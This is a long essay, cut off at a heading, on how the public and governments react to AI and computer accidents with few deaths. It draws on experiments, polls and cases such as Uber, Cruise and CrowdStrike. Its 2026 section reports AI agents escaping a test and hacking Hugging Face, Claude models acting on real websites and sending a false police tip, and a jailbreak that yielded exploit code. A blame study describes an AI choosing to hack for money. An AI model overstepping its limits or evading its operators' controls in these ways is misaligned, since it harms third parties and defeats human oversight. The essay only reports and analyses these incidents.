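Most people have no direct use for the radiation in a reactor, only for the electricity. AI's benefits are much more visible, and they seem to influence opinion more than its risks do. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated 15 of 71 short scenarios on how likely, risky and useful they were, and how positive or negative they would be overall. The scenarios ranged from AI that "creates many jobs" to AI that "considers humans as a threat".

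The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public, and they also gave risk less weight when forming their overall view. In simplified form:

public: overall view = benefit − 1/2 × risk

experts: overall view = benefit − 1/3 × risk

One extra point of benefit makes up for two extra points of risk for the public and three for experts. If an accident made a popular AI product seem two points riskier on the six-point scale, the public's opinion of it would fall as much as if it seemed one point less beneficial.

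That is probably too optimistic for the product's maker. Brauner and colleagues compared people's opinions of different scenarios and did not study how opinions change after an accident. An accident could also lower the perceived benefit. Gabbiadini (2024) found that people who see more social value in AI tend to see less social risk in it. The American ratings of nuclear power and X-rays also show that benefits do not always prevent dread.

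### The signal from a first large AI accident

How much a first large AI accident would alarm people depends partly on its signal value. Dread and unfamiliarity were nearly unrelated across the hazards that Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff studied in 1984, so the correlations they found with signal value can serve as weights:

signal value = 0.58 × dread + 0.71 × unfamiliarity

Here each score is the number of standard deviations above or below the average hazard. Applying the formula to the Italian ratings, in which dread and unfamiliarity are again almost unrelated, gives this result:

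| Hazard | Dread | Unfamiliarity | Predicted signal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | +0.1 | +2.1 | +1.6 |
| Identity theft | +0.8 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Malware | +1.3 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| Sharing information on social media | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Theft of passwords | +0.4 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Phishing | −0.3 | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| Browsing the internet | −2.1 | −0.3 | −1.4 |

Generative AI scores much higher, although the workers rated it as one of the least risky hazards on the list. These results can be compatible because people are unsure what AI can do, so a serious accident could teach them far more than another password theft, which they already know criminals commit.

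The calculation is only a rough guide because it applies weights from students' ratings of mostly physical hazards to seven digital ones. It also compares AI only with other digital hazards, so it can't show whether an AI accident would alarm people more than a reactor accident. The signal value should fall if people become more familiar with AI, and they may already have done so as its use has grown since April 2025.

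The prediction should also differ between kinds of AI, although the evidence for this is weaker. A chatbot that gives bad advice would probably have low signal value, because most users have seen a chatbot make mistakes. If AI failed inside a familiar service, such as card payments, people might see it as another computer outage unless someone told them AI was responsible.

The public's reaction to deliberate misuse of AI is harder to predict. Americans already worry about misuse more than about autonomous agents, so a cyberattack by criminals using AI might mostly confirm what they expected. But, like a terrorist attack, it would also show that people able and willing to do harm are at large.

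An AI agent that caused great damage on its own would probably be the strongest signal, especially if it had evaded its operators' controls. Few people have experienced such an event, and it would be evidence about the future systems that concern 73% of Americans. It might most affect people who had been only somewhat concerned, since they would have more to learn.

The public's reaction to an AI accident could depend as much on the explanation as on the accident itself. At Ginna the operators could point to a burst tube, and the accident was soon forgotten. A costly AI accident might fade in the same way if the developer could find the fault and show that other models don't share it. Without an explanation, people would have good reason to wonder whether similar models, including the one on their phone, might do the same.

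## How people reacted to AI and computer failures with few deaths

Researchers have run experiments on how people react to computer attacks that cost money but no lives, and on whether a failure by one AI system makes people distrust other AI systems. Real failures provide rougher evidence, because pollsters had rarely asked relevant questions just before a failure happened.

### Cyberattacks with and without deaths

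A group led from the University of Haifa in Israel has spent years showing people fictional news reports of cyberattacks. *Cyberterrorism* (Gross, Canetti and Vashdi, 2017) reports three experiments with a total of 2,625 people. The video clips left viewers more anxious and insecure, and more willing to support internet surveillance, regulation and military retaliation. Clips of attacks that caused only economic loss had these effects too.

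*Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021) compared deaths with financial loss more directly. The researchers randomly assigned 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel to watch one of four realistic television reports, or none. In two reports, terrorists derailed a train and killed seven passengers. In the other two, terrorists stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. One attack of each kind was a cyberattack and the other was conventional.

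All four reports raised participants' anxiety and anger compared with watching nothing. Participants supported retaliation about as strongly after the deadly cyberattack as after the deadly conventional attack, but about 0.4 points less, on a six-point scale, after the cyberattack that only stole money. This difference came from the British and Israeli participants, while Americans' support hardly varied.

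People who watched no report supported retaliation as strongly as those who saw the deadly attacks. A follow-up with 737 people suggested that those who knew nothing about the attack had imagined one with many deaths. An official who announces a serious AI incident without saying what happened might therefore cause more alarm than one who gives the details.

Two related experiments also found that the death toll made little difference. Backhaus, Gross and colleagues (2020), in *A cyberterrorism effect?*, showed people attacks on water systems and found that participants' stress and anger did not depend on whether anyone died. Arsenault, Kreps and colleagues (2024), in *Cyber scares and prophylactic policies*, found that support for surveillance did not depend on the death toll or the type of attack, but depended much more on the country.

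The physiological evidence is less consistent. In the water experiment, levels of the stress hormone cortisol were the same whichever report people saw. Axios (2017) described an earlier Haifa study in which cortisol did rise, but participants in that study received the simulated attacks on their own computers and phones. That is probably more stressful than seeing a news report about a reservoir.

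The death toll seems to affect people's desire for revenge much more than their stress or their wish for protection. If an AI system fails by itself, there is no enemy to retaliate against, so people are more likely to demand protective rules.

These results call for caution for several reasons. The researchers measured reactions minutes after a clip, so the results don't show how long the fear lasts. Almost any alarming news would raise anxiety compared with no news. The thefts were tiny next to a disaster costing billions. All the attacks were deliberate, and *The psychological effects of cyber terrorism* (2016) concluded that the effects depend partly on who the attackers and victims are.

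### A ransomware attack on a German hospital

In September 2020 criminals disabled 30 servers at Düsseldorf University Hospital. Staff sent a 78-year-old woman who needed an emergency operation to a hospital about 30 kilometres away, and she died. Prosecutors later concluded that the delay had probably not caused her death. IGCC's *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks* describes a later survey based on the attack, part of a programme of experiments with about 10,000 people in four countries.

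About three weeks after the attack, the researchers surveyed 707 people in the surrounding state. Only 58% could pick the attack out of a list of otherwise invented local events, though it had been national news. Those who knew of it were angrier about cyberattacks and dreaded them more, but were no more anxious. Their confidence that the government could prevent future attacks was also 0.2 points lower on a six-point scale.

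The researchers' explanation was that anger raises confidence in the government and dread lowers it by more. Each point of dread did have the larger effect, but the attack had raised anger much more than dread:

effect through anger: 0.493 × 0.135 ≈ +0.07

effect through dread: 0.163 × −0.370 ≈ −0.06

These effects cancel out, so neither emotion explains the 0.2-point fall. People may have learned that the state could not protect a hospital, which would fit the idea of signal value.

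The attack did not measurably raise dread among people who knew most of the details, which is encouraging for officials who want to explain an accident fully. But nobody had surveyed these people beforehand, and those who follow the news closely may differ from those who don't in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

### Does distrust spread from one AI system to others?

If one company's AI model fails, people may also stop trusting other companies' models. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested this in 13 studies with 3,724 people. Participants read that either an algorithm or an employee had made serious mistakes, such as wrongly cutting a disabled woman's care from 56 hours a week to 32. They then rated how likely a different algorithm or employee, usually in another state, was to make similar mistakes, with 7 meaning "likely".

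| What participants read | Another algorithm | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| False fraud accusations (read by technology workers) | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Wrong unemployment benefits | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| The same, but with a note that the states' algorithms have little in common | 4.64 | 4.45 |

People expected more trouble from the second algorithm than from the second person, and technology workers did so about as much as everyone else. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to a belief that algorithms are much alike. The gap almost disappeared when they told participants that different contractors had built the algorithms. In another study, it disappeared when a person would check the second algorithm's work and make the final decision.

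However, no group in these studies rated the second algorithm without first reading about a failure, so the studies don't show how far trust fell. Some of the gap could reflect existing suspicion of algorithms. Longoni and colleagues answer that such suspicion should have remained after participants read the note about different contractors. But participants were told outright in that note that the algorithms had very little in common, so they may just have followed the hint.

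The effect on what people planned to do was smaller than "distrust" suggests. Participants also rated whether they would apply for disability benefits, on a scale where 7 meant "unlikely". The average was 3.15 after an algorithm's failure and 2.63 after a person's, so people were a little more reluctant to apply after the algorithm failed but still leaned towards applying.

Other experiments had mostly similar results. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), an immoral act by one chatbot worsened people's opinions of chatbots in general. A human assistant's bad behaviour also worsened opinions of other human assistants, but the two experiments together suggested that people judge AI systems more harshly as a group. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reviews evidence of a "one bad apple" effect, in which a poor algorithm makes people less willing to use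 unrelated ones.

The kind of mistake probably matters too. According to *Human Learning about AI* (2024), people treat an AI system's failure at a task humans find easy as strong evidence that it performs badly overall. A disaster that began with such a failure might therefore damage trust more than one that began with a subtle error and caused the same losses.

*Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) reports the main contrary result. When a human expert who was using AI failed, people trusted the expert less but hardly changed their view of the AI. Only 219 people took part in the comparison, so it could have missed a small effect. The result fits the finding about human checks, because in both cases people seem to have treated the person as the one in charge.

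It is sometimes reasonable to distrust other AI systems after one fails. The government algorithms in these studies came from different contractors, so a fault in one was weak evidence of a fault in another. But many of today's AI products run on the same few models. If two banks use the same model, a failure at one is strong evidence that the other could fail too.

### Who gets the blame

People could blame an AI accident on the system, its user or the company that built it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people to judge an invented case in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. The victims lose money and nobody dies, which makes it a small version of a low-casualty AI disaster. The researchers varied how much the AI decided for itself, and participants rated blame from 0 to 100:

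| Who made the decisions | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked for money and told the AI to hack | 47 | 87 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |

Most of the blame moved to the AI once it had chosen the harmful method. The blame did not shift further when the AI had also decided to seek money and influence for itself, although many safety researchers would find that far more worrying. When the story included the developer, participants saw the developer as an important cause too. This led them to hold the user less responsible, but they held the AI no less responsible.

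Carro and Lagnado measured blame and causation but did not ask about fear, so their results do not show whether an AI system with its own goals would alarm people more than one that carried out a request badly. Someone can blame two systems equally for a theft and still think one is much more likely to do something worse.

Who people blame also depends on the setting. The Society for Risk Analysis' *PEOPLE BLAME A VEHICLE’S AUTOMATED SYSTEM MORE THAN ITS DRIVER* reports a study of partly automated cars in which people blamed the system and its manufacturer more than the driver. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people blamed the human driver more when both the human and the automated driver had made a mistake. It also warns of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for a machine they barely controlled.

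No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied the number of deaths or the size of the financial loss in an AI accident. Researchers could easily run one by describing the same AI failure with 0, 10 or 500 deaths and with losses of $1 million or $10 billion, then asking participants about fear, avoidance and regulation.

### Uber and Cruise

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. The safety driver behind the wheel was watching a television programme. Uber stopped its road tests for months and sold the self-driving business in 2020. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, which is a fair example of the moral crumple zone.

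AAA, the American motoring association, found in late 2017 that 63% of US drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. In April 2018, a few weeks after the accident, 73% said so. This is one of the few before-and-after measurements of fear around an AI accident, and a ten-point increase is large. But AAA had also found 78% in early 2017, so the accident may have reversed a recent decline in fear, or the late 2017 figure may have been unusually low. The increase also might not be due to Uber alone, because a Tesla driver using the company's Autopilot system died in a widely reported crash five days after Herzberg.

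Herzberg's death was shocking, but it was also evidence about how safe self-driving cars were. Human drivers in the United States cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, and Uber's test cars had driven roughly three million miles. If they had been as safe as ordinary cars, the chance of a death by then would have been only about 3%. But people would probably have reacted the same way to the first death at any company, so it is fairer to use the industry's total of perhaps ten million miles, which raises the chance to about 11%. It was reasonable to trust self-driving cars less after the accident, and Uber's in particular, but one death was far from proof that the technology was dangerous.

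In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She was badly hurt but survived. California suspended Cruise's permits after accusing it of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, having spent more than $10 billion on Cruise.

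In AAA's January surveys, 68% of drivers were afraid of self-driving cars before the Cruise accident and 66% were after it. The share had jumped from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, without any single accident as prominent as Uber's. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that it was about 60% by 2025 and describes attacks on the cars by members of the public.

So a single injury helped to destroy Cruise without measurably making the public more afraid. Passengers didn't abandon its main rival, Waymo, either. Waymo was selling about 50,000 driverless rides a week by May 2024 and hundreds of thousands a week a year later. The experiments on spreading distrust might have suggested that Waymo would lose passengers, but its passengers had chosen to ride with it, and many had already made safe journeys in its cars, which participants in the experiments had not.

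People may judge a death more harshly when software causes it. Participants in a Dutch experiment on transport policy gave a death caused by a software bug in a self-driving car about four times the weight of one caused by an ordinary car. They gave a death caused by hacking 5.5 times the weight.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems, but nobody has established that anyone died. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, at $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft.

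CrowdStrike's share price fell by 11% on the day of the outage and by more than a third in just over two weeks, but it had recovered completely by November. The company kept about 97% of its subscription business in the quarter that ended in October, almost the same as before. No pollster seems to have measured fear of computer failures before and after the outage, so the claim that it caused little lasting dread is based on what customers and investors did and how quickly news coverage faded.

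| | Uber, 2018 | Cruise, 2023 | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | One death | One serious injury | No confirmed deaths |
| Loss to others | Small | Small | Billions of dollars |
| Fear in polls | Up ten points, back near an earlier level | No increase | Not measured |
| The business | Sold after nearly three years | Closed after 14 months | Recovered within months |

Blame doesn't explain why the outage had milder effects than the Uber and Cruise crashes, because CrowdStrike was more clearly at fault. The company admitted it within hours, and Delta Air Lines sued it. Uber, by contrast, could point to an inattentive driver, and another car had hit the pedestrian before Cruise's did.

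Signal value is a better explanation. Most people had seen a computer crash after an update. CrowdStrike could name the faulty file, withdraw it and explain how to repair the machines, much as the operators at the Ginna nuclear plant could point to a burst tube. The outage did reveal how many essential services depended on one supplier, but that probably worried IT managers more than stranded passengers. A car that failed to recognise a person raised harder questions about what else it would miss.

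How familiar a failure is predicts nearly the same reactions as whether it revealed a new danger, so we can't tell from these cases which explanation is better. Researchers would need a familiar kind of failure that revealed a new danger, or an unfamiliar kind that didn't.

There are also simpler explanations for the different reactions. Herzberg was an identifiable person with a family, and the police released video of the crash, while most victims of the outage lost a day's travel. People could easily refuse to ride in a robotaxi, but they couldn't avoid CrowdStrike because their airline or hospital had chosen it. Corporate customers could leave, but moving thousands of computers to another supplier is slow and expensive. People may therefore have kept relying on CrowdStrike because it was hard to switch, not because they were calm about the outage.

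### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped a controlled test over the summer and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Neither company noticed at first. In mid-September the press was still reporting new details, including that the agents had looked for weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems two months before the main attack.

In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. In one case, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the police system marked it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits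 a false tip...* reported that the police called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable".

These events did almost no damage compared with the CrowdStrike outage, but they made news because of what they suggested about future systems. That makes them nearly pure cases of signal value. The complaint in Philadelphia was about the delay, and California had treated Cruise's missing information similarly. When a company conceals something, or appears to, people have a reason to wonder what else it hasn't mentioned.

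By contrast, the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October caused an enormous loss, but its message was less novel. Hackers took about $6.3 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...*. The attackers had hijacked one of Binance's AI tools, but Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the rest of the operation needed no AI. North Korean hackers had already stolen about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025, so the public could easily see the Binance theft as a larger example of a familiar crime.

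Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A separate network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of US flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* that the outages had drawn attention to AI, although the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its failure. AI was indirectly linked, since organisations were hurrying to repair security flaws that AI had found, and hurried repairs can break things. The director of national intelligence blamed such repairs for the National Security Agency's outage.

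The November outages suggest that people may now suspect AI of causing failures that it didn't. When 8.5 million computers crashed in 2024, few people asked whether AI was responsible. If suspicion now comes this readily, investigators could limit alarm as much by ruling out AI as by finding a fault and getting it fixed.

Nobody seems to have measured public fear before and after the false tip, the Binance theft or the outages. Claims about whether these events frightened the public are based on the tone of the news coverage.

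### Did opinion change?

In September 2026, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since pollsters began asking in March (Reuters, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, 2026).

The "new high" may be chance. The September poll had a margin of error of three points. If August's was the same, the margin for the difference between them is:

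√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

That is more than the measured rise. To have a good chance of detecting a real three-point change, each poll would need about 4,100 people, roughly three times the 1,277 who took part in September.

Other questions asked more than once give no clear sign of a rise:

| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |
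| Unfavourable view of AI (Navigator Research) | 51%, a month earlier | 45%, early October 2026 |
| AI is developing too fast (Pew, then the Associated Press and NORC) | 63%, February 2026 | 64%, October 2026 |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 52%, August 2023 | 52%, mid-2026 |

The third row is the most useful because its two polls were taken before and after the summer's incidents and September's warnings, though different organisations ran them and used different wording. In the last row, the starting year matters. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes concern in Pew's surveys as rising steadily from 37% in 2021, but concern had already reached 52% by 2023.

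SmarterArticles also argues that the events of September made more people believe that AI might destroy humanity. It cites the Politico poll of 13 to 15 September, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk, but a single poll can't show a change. For the nearest earlier figure, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of voters thought extinction likely in a poll that ended on 3 June. The two figures can't be compared, because someone who sees a moderate risk need not think extinction likely. Wording clearly matters a lot, since 53% thought extinction at least somewhat likely in a YouGov survey in October 2025.

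Even if opinion did change in September, it would be hard to attribute the change to the incidents. SmarterArticles reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the company, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development. The Reuters/Ipsos poll began five days later, and 69% of its respondents had followed news about AI companies' calls for slower development and more oversight.

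Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported the Politico result alongside the resignation and the chief executive's essay, and did not mention the escaped agents. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) also linked the result to warnings from the industry. These are journalists' interpretations, but the timing makes the warnings at least as plausible a cause as the incidents.

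Warnings can move some people without any accident. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard about a book that predicts human extinction. The respondents' median estimate of the risk from unrestrained AI development rose from 50% to 70%. The audience chose to attend and was already worried, and Soares co-wrote the book, so the public would probably react much less. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that earlier expert warnings had made the public more interested in regulating AI.

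Fear about jobs is another possible explanation, and it came before the summer's incidents. In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 41% of workers were worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. Someone with that worry could say that AI harms society without having heard of Hugging Face.

There is even less evidence about behaviour. SmarterArticles says that belief rose in September but behaviour did not change. However, its main examples are a protest by about 300 people in London in February and a Gallup survey in March. Both came months before the warnings, so they can't show how people responded. A better test would compare how often the same people used AI, and what they paid for it, in the weeks before and after a disclosure. AI companies have those records but have not published such a comparison.

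## How governments respond to alarming events with few deaths

Governments took several steps on AI in 2026, although polls don't clearly show that the year's incidents made the public more afraid. An alarming event can lead to a new policy in at least four ways:

- Voters become frightened or angry and want the government to do something.
- Officials become alarmed themselves, sometimes because of information the public has never seen.
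- Officials worry that people will blame them if they do nothing and it happens again.
- A group that already has a proposal uses the event to get it adopted.

Only public demand depends on widespread fear, so calm polls after an AI accident wouldn't mean that governments will leave the matter alone.

### Focusing events

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affected American policy. An encyclopedia article, *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, adds that such events can reveal possible future harm as well as present harm. This is close to signal value, and it means a focusing event need not kill anyone.

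In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Nobody died in the grounding, but television showed seabirds and otters covered in oil. Congress had argued about oil spills for roughly 15 years without passing a comprehensive law. In August 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act, with no votes against the final version in either house.

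An event can also help a proposal that has little to do with it. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, largely over prices, and by the middle of 1962 his bill was in trouble. Then Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The United States had few cases because Frances Kelsey, a government reviewer, had held up the drug's approval. Congress passed the bill that October. Its best-known provision required companies to prove that their drugs work, but thalidomide was an effective sedative that wasn't safe.

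Laws passed after an AI disaster might likewise be based more on existing proposals than on what went wrong. Several groups have proposals ready. After the summer's incidents with AI agents, for example, Mackenzie Arnold of the policy group LawAI called for mandatory incident reporting, government power to investigate, and more information about how AI companies use their own models internally.

Some focusing events change very little. Birkland found that engineers and earthquake scientists organised to press for better earthquake preparation, but no comparable group did so for hurricanes. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 was sudden, rare and very expensive. Congress held a hearing but passed no law in response. The losses were spread over thousands of firms and millions of travellers, few of whom had much reason to organise. The Biden administration had proposed making software companies liable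 for insecure products, but no such bill was close to passing.

### Officials' own judgement of risk

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to ordinary citizens. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors, and were more likely to stick with a failing project because they had already spent money on it. The study didn't cover dreaded hazards, so it can't show how politicians would react to radiation or AI. Officials who take expert advice might stay calmer, since experts have usually rated nuclear power as much less risky than the public does, but the study gives no reason to assume that politicians are immune to the public's mistakes.

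Experts also disagree more about the risks of AI than about those of radiation. In the survey by Brauner and colleagues, academics saw less risk in AI than the public did, but some safety researchers at AI companies are far more worried than most voters. An official can therefore find a qualified adviser to support almost any level of alarm.

Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Healy and Malhotra found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, even though they estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. A politician therefore has good reason to wait for a disaster and then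 respond visibly.

Fear of blame can also lead officials to keep a contaminated district closed for too long. If they reopen it early, residents who later develop cancer may blame them, even though doctors can't tell which cancers the radiation caused. Waiting another month spreads the losses across many businesses and customers, and officials can say they were being careful. In Goiânia, political and public pressure led officials to set much stricter limits than international bodies recommended.

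### The cost of one more month

After a dirty bomb, officials decide how thoroughly the area must be cleaned and when people may return, so their decisions add to the cost of the attack. Los Angeles officials told Giesecke and colleagues that they would listen to the public and to businesses, which might press for a quick reopening. Residents would want access too, but they would also want assurances of safety and might not believe them.

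In the Los Angeles estimates, if fear of leftover contamination causes half of all fear-related losses, another month of closure would pay for itself only if it prevented at least 31% of the losses from that fear. Both the one-half share and the total fear-related losses are very uncertain, so the table gives the break-even percentage under other assumptions. As before, the investors' part of the loss is assumed to change in proportion to the fall in property prices.

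| Assumed fall in property prices | If a quarter of the fear is about contamination | If half is | If all of it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 175% (impossible) | 88% | 44% |
| 15% (used in the study) | 63% | 31% | 16% |
| 36% | 27% | 13% | 7% |

The extra month could be clearly worth its cost or a complete waste, and officials would have to decide without knowing which. They would know roughly what the month cost but might never learn how much fear it had prevented. The calculation also leaves out any cancers the extra cleaning would prevent, which count in favour of waiting.

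Waiting costs less when people can work from home. If staff could do half of the district's lost work elsewhere, the month would cost about $0.95 billion and the break-even share would fall from 31% to 16%. Giesecke and colleagues recognised that remote work would reduce the pressure for a quick clean-up. They also suggested federal subsidies to offset the higher returns and wages that investors and workers demand. Subsidies would mostly shift the cost to taxpayers, but they might stop firms from leaving while the fear fades.

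After an AI disaster, officials would have to decide whether to suspend only the model that failed, every product built on it, or similar models from other companies too. Suppose, using invented figures, that suspending a payment system costs the economy $200 million a day, and that people would later avoid card payments, at a cost of $3 billion. Keeping the system suspended for five more days of testing would cost $1 billion, so the tests would have to prevent a third of that avoidance to pay for themselves. Tests that prevented less could still be worthwhile if they also found a fault that would have caused a second failure.

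Officials would also have to decide what counts as proof of safety. A clean-up crew can show that a street meets a radiation dose limit, but governments have not agreed on a comparable standard for AI models.

### Four measures from 2026

Four of the year's best-known government and voter decisions on AI had different causes:

| Measure | Most likely driver | Effect by early December |
|---|---|---|
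| US export controls on two Anthropic models | Security policy | Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days |
| European Commission inquiries | Incidents with AI agents | Requests for information |
| Britain's Manchester Compact | General concern about future AI | None yet, as it is a proposal |
| US votes on data centres | Local costs | Limits on building in most places that voted |

The American order shows that officials can act on an alarming discovery before anyone is hurt. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected organisations. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

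The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, the suspension kept little from attackers that they couldn't get elsewhere.

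Before the government lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests, so the stricter standard has a continuing drawback, as a stricter clean-up limit does. The 99% figure covers only one known technique and is weak evidence of how well the filter would block techniques nobody has found yet.

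Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are now drafting a scale for the severity of such bypasses. It would be based on how much a bypass helps an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. Officials could use such a scale to decide in advance what would justify a suspension.

Public demand probably had little to do with the order, because the discovery was technical and the government acted within three days of the release. Officials' reasons are disputed. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected officials were continuing a feud over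 military uses of Claude and weren't seriously frightened by the model. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), also thought the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic".

The feud can't easily explain why the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners on 26 June, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. But *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI may have agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

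These steps changed how companies release AI models, without a new law. An executive order of 2 June had called for a "voluntary framework" and ruled out mandatory licensing. The legal site Just Security pointed out that the government couldn't lawfully have imposed licensing without authority from a statute. Ten days later, export controls kept a model off the market anyway. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the administration still hadn't published the framework, and that it was unclear which models it covered. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent.)

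The European inquiries have the clearest link to actual incidents. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. The European Commission's AI Office thought the companies' voluntary disclosures were insufficient and asked both for more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog's account of a Euronews report. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January and could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. The Commission says only that it is assessing the replies.

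Even here, the power to act came from a law that predated the incidents. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, just after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. If the same attack had come a year earlier, the Commission could have done much less about it. The Act may still not apply, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

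Britain's proposal was mainly a response to what AI might do in future. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The summer's incidents may have made disclosure seem more urgent. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although a parliamentary committee had called for a law in September.

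Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a count of 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states in November. Voters sided against the industry almost everywhere, with Harwood, North Dakota, an exception. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that opponents were concerned about utility bills, water and air pollution. These would be good reasons to oppose a data centre even if it weren't used for AI, so the votes are not a public verdict on AI.

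The Center for American Progress sees anger at data centres as partly distrust of AI. That's plausible, because people who feel powerless over AI can vote to stop a local data centre. The claim would be easier to judge if pollsters asked the same voters about a factory that used as much electricity and water.

### Strong concern without a law

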